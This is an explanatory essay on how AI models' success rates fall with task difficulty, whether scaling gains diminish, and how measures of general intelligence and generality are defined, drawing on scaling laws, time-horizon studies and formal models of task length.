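# How AI performance varies with task difficulty, and whether scaling gains diminish

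## What it means for AI performance to fall with difficulty

AI systems, like people, succeed less often as their tasks get harder. Researchers study this mostly in large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write software or work through a problem over many steps. They usually measure performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If they also measure each task's difficulty, they can plot a model's success rate against it, and the line generally slopes down.

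Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more data, and more computation (compute). They use training compute to produce a model and inference compute to run the finished model on a task, where it may write out longer reasoning or make several attempts. Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts each step from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 70 times the compute of the previous model.

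### The pessimistic argument

Put together, the downward slope and the growing bill yield an argument about the future:

1. A model's success rate falls as tasks get harder.
2. Scaling moves the falling curve towards harder tasks, but each further unit of input moves it less than the unit before.
3. So scaling will not bring success on the hardest tasks.

The argument combines two separate questions. The first is how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get harder, which testing that model alone can answer. The second is how far this curve shifts from one model to the next. Answering it requires testing at least two models and knowing what went into each.

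How steeply a model's performance falls with difficulty is often mistaken for evidence of whether newer models can handle harder tasks before their performance falls. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of reasoning tasks with adjustable settings, reports that the score of OpenAI's o3-mini dropped by 71.9% on code tasks and 33.8% on graph problems between the easy and hard settings, and interprets such drops as a sign of shallow competence. But any system of finite ability does worse once tasks are hard enough, and the size of the drop depends on how far apart the designers set "easy" and "hard". The drop also doesn't show at what difficulty the performance of o3-mini's successors would fall.

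*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families. In both, extra parameters added only marginally to ability between the two largest models, which in Meta's Llama family had 90 billion and 405 billion parameters. This supports the claim that scaling gains diminish, but only for parameter count. In the same tests, models trained in step-by-step reasoning did clearly better on logic and quantity, so other inputs were still improving performance.

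The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Returns can shrink forever and still add up without limit. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute doubled the length of task that a model could manage. Each extra unit of compute would add less than the last, but with enough compute a model could manage a task of any length. For the conclusion to follow, there must be either a ceiling on performance or a price that nobody will pay. Forethought stresses that quality rises far more slowly than cost, though developers started with a lot of room to spend more, and the revenue from better models may grow faster than their technical scores.

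Diminishing returns are measured against inputs, such as compute, rather than against time. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, performance could improve steadily each year even with diminishing returns to compute.

### Four measures of difficulty

The first premise has no definite content until someone says what "harder" means. Four measures are common.

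A task's difficulty can be measured by how long it takes people to complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people with the right expertise on each task. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the models of early 2025 succeeded on almost all tasks that took people under 4 minutes and on fewer than 10% of those that took more than about 4 hours. METR uses such data to calculate a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate.

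One measure of difficulty is the human failure rate, the share of people who get a question wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, groups the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles that all three judgments missed and 46.8% of those that all three got right. The pattern was less regular for smaller models. The failure rate also depends on which people answer, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons between humans and AI in general.

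Difficulty can be measured by rating the demands a question makes. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand, with levels from 0 to 5 and above, and had a language model use them to rate 16,108 questions. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved without her seeing may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Adding pieces or steps to a puzzle makes it harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. Without written reasoning, even the best model tested had made a mistake in more than half of its runs before turn 15.

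These measures can contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. Someone who gets each sum right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Measured by size, the exercise is ten times harder than one sum, but its rated demand for quantitative reasoning is the same. They address this with a separate scale, "volume", for the amount of work.

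The tasks that are hard for people can also differ from those that are hard for AI. In the Dutch study, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments missed, and the researchers found no single reason why. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed about half of the technical tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but failed almost completely on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark that people often solve in a few minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such uneven performance "jagged".

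One way round the mismatch is to measure difficulty from the models' own results. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, uses right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applied it to language models and found that on most datasets the resulting difficulties had little or no positive correlation with human-based ones. This approach risks circularity, since a question that models fail is then hard by definition. The study partly addresses this by showing that models outside the original group, from the Qwen3 family, also did steadily worse on questions with higher estimated difficulty. So questions that are hard for some language models tend to be hard for others, though they are often not the ones that are hard for humans.

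### The success curve

A few test results scattered over a range of difficulties are awkward to compare, so researchers usually fit a smooth curve through them. The standard choice is the logistic curve, which starts near 100%, falls most quickly in the middle and flattens out towards zero. With human working time *t* as the measure of difficulty, a simple version is

P = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where P is the probability of success and *h* is the model's ability, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The odds of success (successes per failure) are then *h*/*t*, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds. The S shape appears when the horizontal axis gives equal space to each doubling of time. METR fits logistic curves to human task length, and Zhou and colleagues fit them to rated levels; both read off the point of 50% success.

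An invented example shows what the curve does to gains. Take a model with an ability of 60 minutes and double the ability three times:

| Task length | h = 60 min | h = 120 min | h = 240 min | h = 480 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 80% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| 60 min | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 240 min | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 960 min | 6% | 11% | 20% | 33% |

The first doubling, from 60 to 120 minutes, adds 9 percentage points on the shortest tasks, 17 on the one-hour tasks, 13 on the four-hour tasks and 5 on the longest. These gains differ even though the odds of success double in every row, because doubling the odds adds the most percentage points when the success rate is near 50%.

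Along the rows, three successive doublings add 9, 5 and then 3 points on 15-minute tasks, but 5, 9 and then 13 points on 960-minute tasks. When models' ability grows at a constant rate, a benchmark of short tasks will therefore show shrinking gains, and a benchmark of long tasks will show growing gains for a while.

The formula P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b) adds a parameter *b* for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table uses *b* = 1. With *b* = 2 and the same ability of 60 minutes, a model has a 94% chance of success at 15 minutes and 6% at 240 minutes, compared with 80% and 20% when *b* = 1. The two models have the same ability but very different reliability. Since *h* sets the task length at which success is 50%, and *b* sets only how steeply success falls around that point, a steep fall is not evidence that *h* has stopped changing.

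### What the scaling laws measure

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns concerns prediction error, which is a different quantity from success on tasks. During training a model repeatedly guesses the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is low when it gave high probability to the token that in fact came next. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the relation in what became known as the Chinchilla study. In the form now common,

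L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is a floor set by the unpredictability of text itself, and the remaining term is the reducible error. To halve the reducible error a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/α), and to halve it again, by the same factor again. Equal proportional cuts need equal multiplications. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, put the factor at roughly 90 for the Chinchilla results. A quarter of the original error would then cost about 8,100 times the original compute.

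Forethought calculates from Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 that halving the loss takes a million times the compute. This differs from the factor of 90 partly because Kaplan's relation had no floor, so the million applies to the whole loss, while the 90 applies only to the part above the floor. Forethought also notes that Hoffmann's curve bends away from a straight power law, and counts this as still worse scaling. But a floor would produce such a bend even if the part of the loss above it followed a power law exactly.

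On either figure, the returns in loss diminish severely. The problem with the pessimistic argument is the step from loss to task performance. Fogelson and colleagues give a simple model of the link. If an answer needs T correct tokens in a row, and the reducible loss per token is L, the chance of a correct answer is about e^(−LT). As an illustration, with an answer of 100 tokens and a loss of 0.04, the model succeeds 2% of the time, and successive halvings of the loss raise this to 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. Each halving requires the same multiple of compute, but the gain rises from 12 percentage points to 23 and then 24 before falling to 17.

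Real training runs show a similar shape. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The negative logarithm of accuracy followed a power law in training compute, so accuracy can follow an S-shaped curve. On the benchmarks ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, accuracy gains accelerated at small compute budgets and slowed at large ones. The paper's basic formula assumes that accuracy on every benchmark approaches 100% with unlimited compute, which no experiment of this size could test.

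Papers disagree about how well loss predicts task scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that average loss hides changes on individual tokens, and that no simple formula fits the behaviour of all tasks. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) had more success by fitting a separate loss curve and a separate S-curve for each of 17 tasks instead of using the average. For a model left out of the fit, it predicted an overall score of 0.384, and the true score was 0.387. Such forecasts need results on the same tasks, so there is little data to fit for tasks that no model yet solves.

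Developers train current models on text, then on instructions and human preferences. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later stage can change task performance substantially even when the compute used in the first stage stays the same. Using more compute at inference can also improve performance, and the loss curve doesn't reflect that either.

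### Three answers

Some researchers think the limit is real. According to Sinha and colleagues, Shojaee and colleagues claimed in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, give only an illusion of thinking because they eventually fail as a puzzle gets longer. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue from the loss curve that returns to compute shrink so much that companies with exponentially growing budgets will have little advantage over everyone else.

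Sinha and colleagues argue that models can complete longer tasks as their accuracy per step improves. If a task fails at the first wrong step, and each step has the same independent chance of success, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. The task can be ten times longer after a gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps. These assumptions are generous, and the researchers found in their own experiments that accuracy per step fell as a task went on.

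The remaining view is that the usual scales cannot settle whether gains diminish. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the same progress can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson have moved some way towards this view. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which they co-authored, the answer now depends on whether the user values greater accuracy on tasks of a fixed length, which cannot exceed 100%, or longer tasks at a fixed accuracy, which have no such limit.

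## How general intelligence is defined for measurement

A success curve shows how one system does on one set of tasks. To call the system generally intelligent, a researcher also has to decide which tasks to include, how much to weight each one, and whether success on hard tasks can make up for failure on easy ones. Researchers have made these choices differently, and the choices affect what a fall in performance on harder tasks means.

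### Success weighted by simplicity

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of the paper's examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will learn this from earlier rounds and change its guess.

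They turn the definition into a score that covers every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 5-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 15-bit program.

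The justification for this weighting is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. An agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well in the environments with the most weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

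A simple environment can be difficult. A short program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, if it had unlimited time. K does not depend on running time, so an environment containing this opponent would have a fairly high weight even though almost any agent would lose to it. The formula therefore weights environments by the length of the shortest program that describes them, which differs from every sense of difficulty used so far.

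The score also has a ceiling, because the weights of all environments add up to at most 1. If an agent masters increasingly complex environments at a steady pace, its score must eventually rise by less and less, because the remaining environments have little total weight. A plot of this score against compute could therefore show diminishing returns that come entirely from the weighting.

Nobody is likely to draw that plot, because no program can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to base a practical test on the definition.

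### Learning from little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by task success alone. A developer who knows the test tasks in advance can build the solutions into the system or train it on unlimited examples, raising its skill as far as resources allow. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to acquire new skills. A measure of intelligence has to control for prior knowledge, experience and "generalization difficulty", which is roughly how far the test tasks are from anything the system has prepared for.

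Under this definition, the same puzzle can be trivial for a system trained on thousands like it and very demanding for one that wasn't. Two systems with identical success curves can therefore differ greatly in intelligence. Similarly, if scaling improves a model's success curve only because the model saw more examples of the same kind of task, the model has not become more intelligent.

Chollet's examples from human psychology show how much a task's difficulty depends on the solver. People can find a nearly optimal shortest route through a small number of points on a plane, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet argues that finding the shortest route resembles navigation, which human brains evolved to do, while finding the longest does not.

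He concludes that no intelligence is universal, and that measuring intelligence makes sense only over a stated range of tasks. He proposes the range of tasks humans can do, openly disagreeing with Legg and Hutter, whose scale makes no reference to people. To keep a test fair, he would use only tasks that need no knowledge beyond what people are probably born with. This knowledge includes the facts that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry. He would exclude tests that need language or schooling.

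*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this work, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Legg and Hutter had considered the same question, asking whether a young child, who learns fast but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult. They too gave weight to adapting quickly. Their score favors fast learning indirectly, because an agent that learns slowly misses reward while it learns.

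### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses people as the reference, but it measures what a system can do, not how it learned to do it. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results. People grade the system by hand on tasks in each domain, many of them adapted from human tests.

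| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This score sets a single threshold in each domain, the level of a proficient adult, and gives no extra points for exceeding it. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model could solve research problems and gain no points there. Only one point remained across knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics combined, so future gains have to come mostly from the domains where models were weak. A stalled total wouldn't show whether models were still getting better at harder mathematics.

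*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging the domain scores lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero because neither could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all the domain scores alongside the total.

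They also warn that developers can use a strength in one area to mask a weakness in another. For example, a model with a very long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can hold an entire codebase in that window and appear to remember it. They expect this approach to fail on work that takes days or weeks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with naming a precise comparison group, but notes that it does not specify whether a system needs only to perform when prompted. This matters for long tasks, where a system has to keep working without a person supplying each question.

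### Capability and generality

Unlike the definitions above, the one Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* is based on the shape of the success curve. They observe that any agent with limited resources must fail somewhere, so general intelligence should not be defined as success at everything. They call an agent fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, wherever that level is.

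This definition splits general intelligence into two quantities. Capability is how far up the difficulty scale an agent's successes reach, and generality is how completely the agent covers the tasks below that limit. A specialist is a familiar example of high capability with low generality. An agent could also, in principle, have low capability and high generality, like an assistant that can do a very wide range of tasks as long as they are all simple.

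Let x be difficulty, starting from 0, and let ψ(x) be the agent's success rate on tasks of that difficulty, between 0 and 1. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(x) dx

Generality needs one more quantity, which gives successes on harder tasks more weight:

M = ∫ x·ψ(x) dx

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. If an agent solves everything up to its limit and nothing beyond, this average is exactly half of the limit, so 2M equals Ψ². In every other case 2M is larger. The spread S measures the excess, and generality Γ is its inverse:

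S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

Four invented agents on a scale from 0 to 10 show how this works.

| Agent | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Success falls evenly from 100% at 0 to nothing at 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Solves half of the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves nothing up to 5, everything beyond | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

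All four have the same capability, and on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each level they would all score 50%. But they would be very different to work with. A user who sees the first agent solve a task at level 4 knows that it will also solve any task at level 3. With the third agent, knowing a task's difficulty doesn't help the user predict whether the agent will succeed.

By this definition, the agent whose performance falls most abruptly as difficulty rises is the most general, so a steep decline like those in *REASONING GYM* is not in itself a defect. Failing on tasks well below its limit makes an agent less general. A researcher who wants to show that a model's competence is shallow should therefore look for failures on the easy settings.

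High generality does not imply high ability, however. An agent that solved everything up to level 1 and nothing else would still have infinite generality. The measure also depends on the tasks in the test. A program that can only play chess could score as perfectly general on a test made up of chess problems.

For a symmetrical S-shaped curve that starts near 100%, capability is about the same as ability as used so far, the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time. Spread corresponds to the curve's steepness. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that if success falls off along a normal (bell-curve) distribution, the spread equals the distribution's standard deviation. So the steepness parameter *b* in the earlier formula plays much the same role as generality, while *h* is closer to capability.

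The match with human task times is not exact. The area under the curve has to be finite, but the tail of the simple curve P = 1 / (1 + t/h) shrinks too slowly for that. If difficulty is task length in minutes, an agent with that curve has infinite capability, however short its time horizon. Capability and spread are both finite only if *b* is above 2 or there is a maximum task length.

Capability also depends on how the difficulty levels are numbered. Suppose someone relabelled the ten levels by their squares, so that the scale ran from 0 to 100. The two agents' results would not change, but their capabilities would no longer be equal. The agent that solves everything up to the old level 5 would have a capability of 25, and the agent that solves half the tasks at every level would have 50. The first agent would still have infinite generality, because its cut-off would still be clean.

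### What the measure shows on real test-takers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to people, animals and machines. To compare tests with different scales, they rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1. An agent that solves every task up to its difficulty limit gets 1, one whose success doesn't depend on difficulty gets 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks gets −1.

In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters. The researchers calculated each series' difficulty from its mathematical complexity, without using anyone's results. Two programs designed around arithmetic progressions had high capability, but most of the people had higher generality. An average score would not have shown that the programs solved some difficult series that followed the pattern they were built for but failed on simple series that followed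 another.

In contrast, the success rate of ten rats on the odour span task changed little with difficulty. In this task, a rat has to pick out a new smell from those it has already met, and the difficulty is the number of smells it must remember. The usual score is the number of correct choices before the first error, which assumes perfect performance up to a memory limit. The researchers take the nearly constant success rate as a reason to doubt that such a limit exists.

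Alternatively, the number of smells may be a poor measure of what makes the task hard for a rat. If a difficulty scale doesn't match what an agent finds hard, the agent's successes will look scattered and its generality will come out low, even if it would show a clean cut-off on a better scale. The same problem can arise when language models are tested on scales of human difficulty, which often don't match what the models find hard.

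### Correlated tests and the g factor

Psychologists studied generality in groups of people long before anyone tried to measure it in a single agent. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. Factor analysis is a statistical method for identifying a small number of hidden variables that could explain such correlations. When it is applied to mental tests, one variable usually accounts for much of the variation in scores. Spearman called this variable *g*, for general.

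The g factor describes differences within a population. If everyone in a group had identical scores, there would be no g to find, however intelligent the group. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress this because AI systems have no natural population. Anyone can add many copies of an unusual program that solves only one narrow set of hard problems, and all the other systems will then look like the exceptions in the analysis. Capability and generality avoid this problem as long as difficulty is measured from the tasks themselves and not from other agents' results.

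The two ideas gave different results in their own data. They gave 496 people 23 maze puzzles, and no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance. By the standards of factor analysis, there was no general ability. Yet some participants had very high generality, solving nearly every maze up to their limit, while 13% did worse on easier mazes than on harder ones.

Language models show something like a g factor. Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024 that models' capabilities are interrelated, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite them as finding that these capabilities correlate highly with training compute. A single score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, is useful only to the extent that models' results on those benchmarks are correlated.

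The correlations between tests need not come from a single faculty inside the models. Developers who spend more on training usually use more data of every kind, which would improve knowledge, arithmetic and translation together. Test scores will then correlate strongly across a population that ranges from small, cheap models to very large ones, much as they would across children aged 5 to 15. Ilić and Gignac ask in their paper's title whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or achievement.

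Chollet adds that any such factor is general only across tasks humans can do, because test designers leave out the others. He compares it to physical fitness. If researchers tested many people on a sprint, a marathon, a swim and sit-ups, the results would all correlate, and factor analysis would find a physical g. The human body would still be unsuited to some environments, such as the surface of Venus.

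### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman also proposed that g accounts for more of the differences in test scores in less able groups than in more able ones, which psychologists call his law of diminishing returns. For example, vocabulary might predict arithmetic well among people with low overall scores but less well among people with high overall scores, because some of them are exceptional with words and others with numbers. The "returns" are correlations between tests, not the ability gained from extra training, data or compute, so the law doesn't support the argument that scaling must run out.

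The law is controversial even among psychologists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the finding arises partly because test designers remove very easy and very hard questions to bring out differences between people. They used their own measures to ask a related question, whether agents with higher capability are less general.

Capability and generality were only weakly correlated in most of the 13 combinations of test-takers and difficulty measures, with a median correlation of 0.11. The correlation was positive in ten combinations and negative in three. It was 0.03 among the people who did the mazes and 0.36 among those who did the letter series.

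The highest and lowest values are the least reliable. The highest, 0.92, came from an object-recognition test that compared humans, macaque monkeys and image-recognition networks, and the researchers say that the test's narrow range of difficulty may have produced the correlation. The lowest, −0.32, came from 419 programs that classify iris flowers by petal and sepal size. When the researchers used a different measure of how hard each flower is to classify, the same data gave 0.11, so this result is weak evidence for either a positive or a negative correlation.

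This doesn't refute Spearman's law in its original form, which compares correlations between tests in different groups. The study covered systems such as flower classifiers, chess programs and video-game players, but no modern language models. Its results give no reason to expect that a more capable system must become less general, but they can't show how generality has changed as language models have grown.

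### Whether intelligence is the right target

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI researchers should measure generality rather than intelligence. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for language models: that a good system does well on a broad range of tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can stand for all the rest, and that intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its success. They think only the first assumption holds up.

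They argue that psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. They also compare models' results on ARC-AGI, the visual puzzles based on Chollet's ideas, with LMArena, a ranking of models by which answers people prefer. Models that did better on one did not reliably do better on the other, and results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text were no more consistent. Finally, they use Occam's razor to argue against the view that intelligence is real. If overlap between tasks can explain why a system that does well on one also does well on others, there is no need to assume a hidden general ability. Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument against Spearman in 1916.

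Chollet's comparison with fitness can serve as a reply, though he wrote it six years earlier. Fitness has no agreed definition and no single organ behind it, and a fit person's sprint time may not predict much about how well they play basketball. Doctors and coaches still find the idea useful, and they can measure it with a varied set of tests. Similarly, ARC-AGI tests how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles and was never meant to predict which chatbot people like best, so a weak link between its scores and people's preferences shows that the two measure different things.

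In their alternative, Dhar and colleagues define generality in two conflicting ways, first as average performance over a distribution of tasks and later as the inverse of a spread. In the example above, the agent that solves everything up to level 5 and the agent that solves half of everything have the same average, so the first definition makes them equally general. Yet Dhar and colleagues themselves argue that an average can't distinguish such agents.

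Their spread formula also differs from the 2021 one that they cite. It measures how widely an agent's successes scatter around their own average difficulty:

S² = ∫ (x − x̄)²·ψ(x) dx

where x̄ is that average difficulty. On the scale from 0 to 10, an agent that solves everything up to 5 gets a generality of 0.31. An agent that fails everything up to 5 and solves everything beyond gets 0.31 as well, because the formula is indifferent to where on the scale the successes lie. A perfect agent that solves every task gets 0.11, less than the 0.15 of an agent that solves half of the tasks at every level. The 2021 formula has none of these problems, so the error doesn't sink the proposal, but anyone who adopts it should use the older version.

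Dropping the word "intelligence" also doesn't settle the hardest choice, which is how much probability to give each task when averaging over a distribution of tasks. Legg and Hutter used a rule based on simplicity, and Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten domains equally. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample, but leave evaluators to decide what it should represent.

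## Mathematical models of success on longer and harder tasks

A logistic curve describes how success falls with difficulty but doesn't explain why. Other models are based on the idea that longer tasks have more chances for error. They predict how much the length of tasks a system can finish should increase as its accuracy improves, and how reliable the system should be on tasks much shorter or longer than those it completes half the time.

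### A chain of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the system completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Any other success rate can take the place of 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success | Success on a 100-step task |
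|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 | 99% |

Pessimists about scaling can point to the table's 99% row, where the system fails most 100-step tasks, while optimists can point to the tenfold gain in task length from each row to the next. Sinha and colleagues, who derive the formula, say that people usually cite it to make the pessimistic point.

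The gain is large only when accuracy is already high. Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 80% lengthens the task from one step to about three. When p is near 100%, −ln p is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

Sinha and colleagues also calculate the accuracy a system would need on each step for its task length to keep doubling. For tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, the required accuracies are 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, and the sixth requires about one. Gains on a benchmark of single steps would therefore diminish sharply while task length kept doubling.

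### From compute to task length

To bring in compute, call the error per step e. When e is small, the 50% length is about 0.69/e. If the error falls as a power of compute, so that e = k·C^(−a), then

n ≈ (0.69/k)·C^a

Doubling the length takes 2^(1/a) times the compute. For illustration, that is 4 times the compute if a = 0.5 and about 1,000 times if a = 0.1.

For any a below 1, each extra unit of compute adds fewer steps than the one before, but the length still grows without limit. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the length by the same factor, which is 3.2 when a = 0.5 and 1.26 when a = 0.1.

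Fogelson and colleagues make the same derivation. With their Chinchilla factor, doubling the task length would take about 90 times the training compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 90-fold increase takes more than three years, whereas METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. So training compute alone, on the Chinchilla curve, can't explain METR's trend. Better algorithms, later stages of training and more inference compute may account for the difference. Errors on the steps of a task may also fall faster than the loss on text would suggest.

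*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) directly measured error per step in models that reason by generating a sequence of images. On text tasks such as multiplication, the median error fell from 0.174 with 7.6 million parameters to 0.064 with 130 million, following a power law with exponent 0.36. On a curve-tracing task, the exponent was 0.34. The fitted curves predicted the error of a 458-million-parameter model to within 2% and 8%. If the chain model held for these tasks, doubling the task length would take about seven or eight times as many parameters. The models are tiny by current standards, and the increase in compute would depend on how much training data the larger models get.

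Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start instead from the observation that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They argue that if spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms, growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, which implies slower compute growth, they forecast that systems able to complete one-month tasks 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. They describe their experimental evidence as limited, and their model assumes that AI cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

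All of these calculations depend on the error per step continuing to fall towards zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows that a system with a fixed chance q of an error at every step, and no way to recover, fails a task of K steps with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K, which approaches certainty as K grows. If the error could not fall below 0.1%, no amount of compute would take the 50% length past 693 steps. Any single finished model has such a limit, but the argument against scaling holds only if successive models share the same error floor.

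If there is no such floor, task length and accuracy per step lead to opposite conclusions about the value of spending more. Fogelson and colleagues compare two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates. They prove that the gap between the two eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as accuracy. If the measure has no maximum, the gap persists under mild conditions, unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Task length grows far faster than that if it follows C^a, so the lead of the developer with more compute would keep widening even after both were close to 100% accuracy on single steps.

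### Half-lives

Real tasks rarely come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses minutes of human working time in place of steps. His subject is AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or searching files. He borrows the hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. Here it means the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet. The simplest assumption is that this chance is always the same, as it is for a radioactive atom. Success then halves with every further h minutes:

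P = 0.5^(t/h)

The time horizon h is the agent's half-life. With a half-life of 60 minutes, the agent has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of about 9 minutes, 99% on tasks of about 52 seconds and 99.9% on tasks of about 5 seconds. These times are how long the tasks take a person, however long the agent takes.

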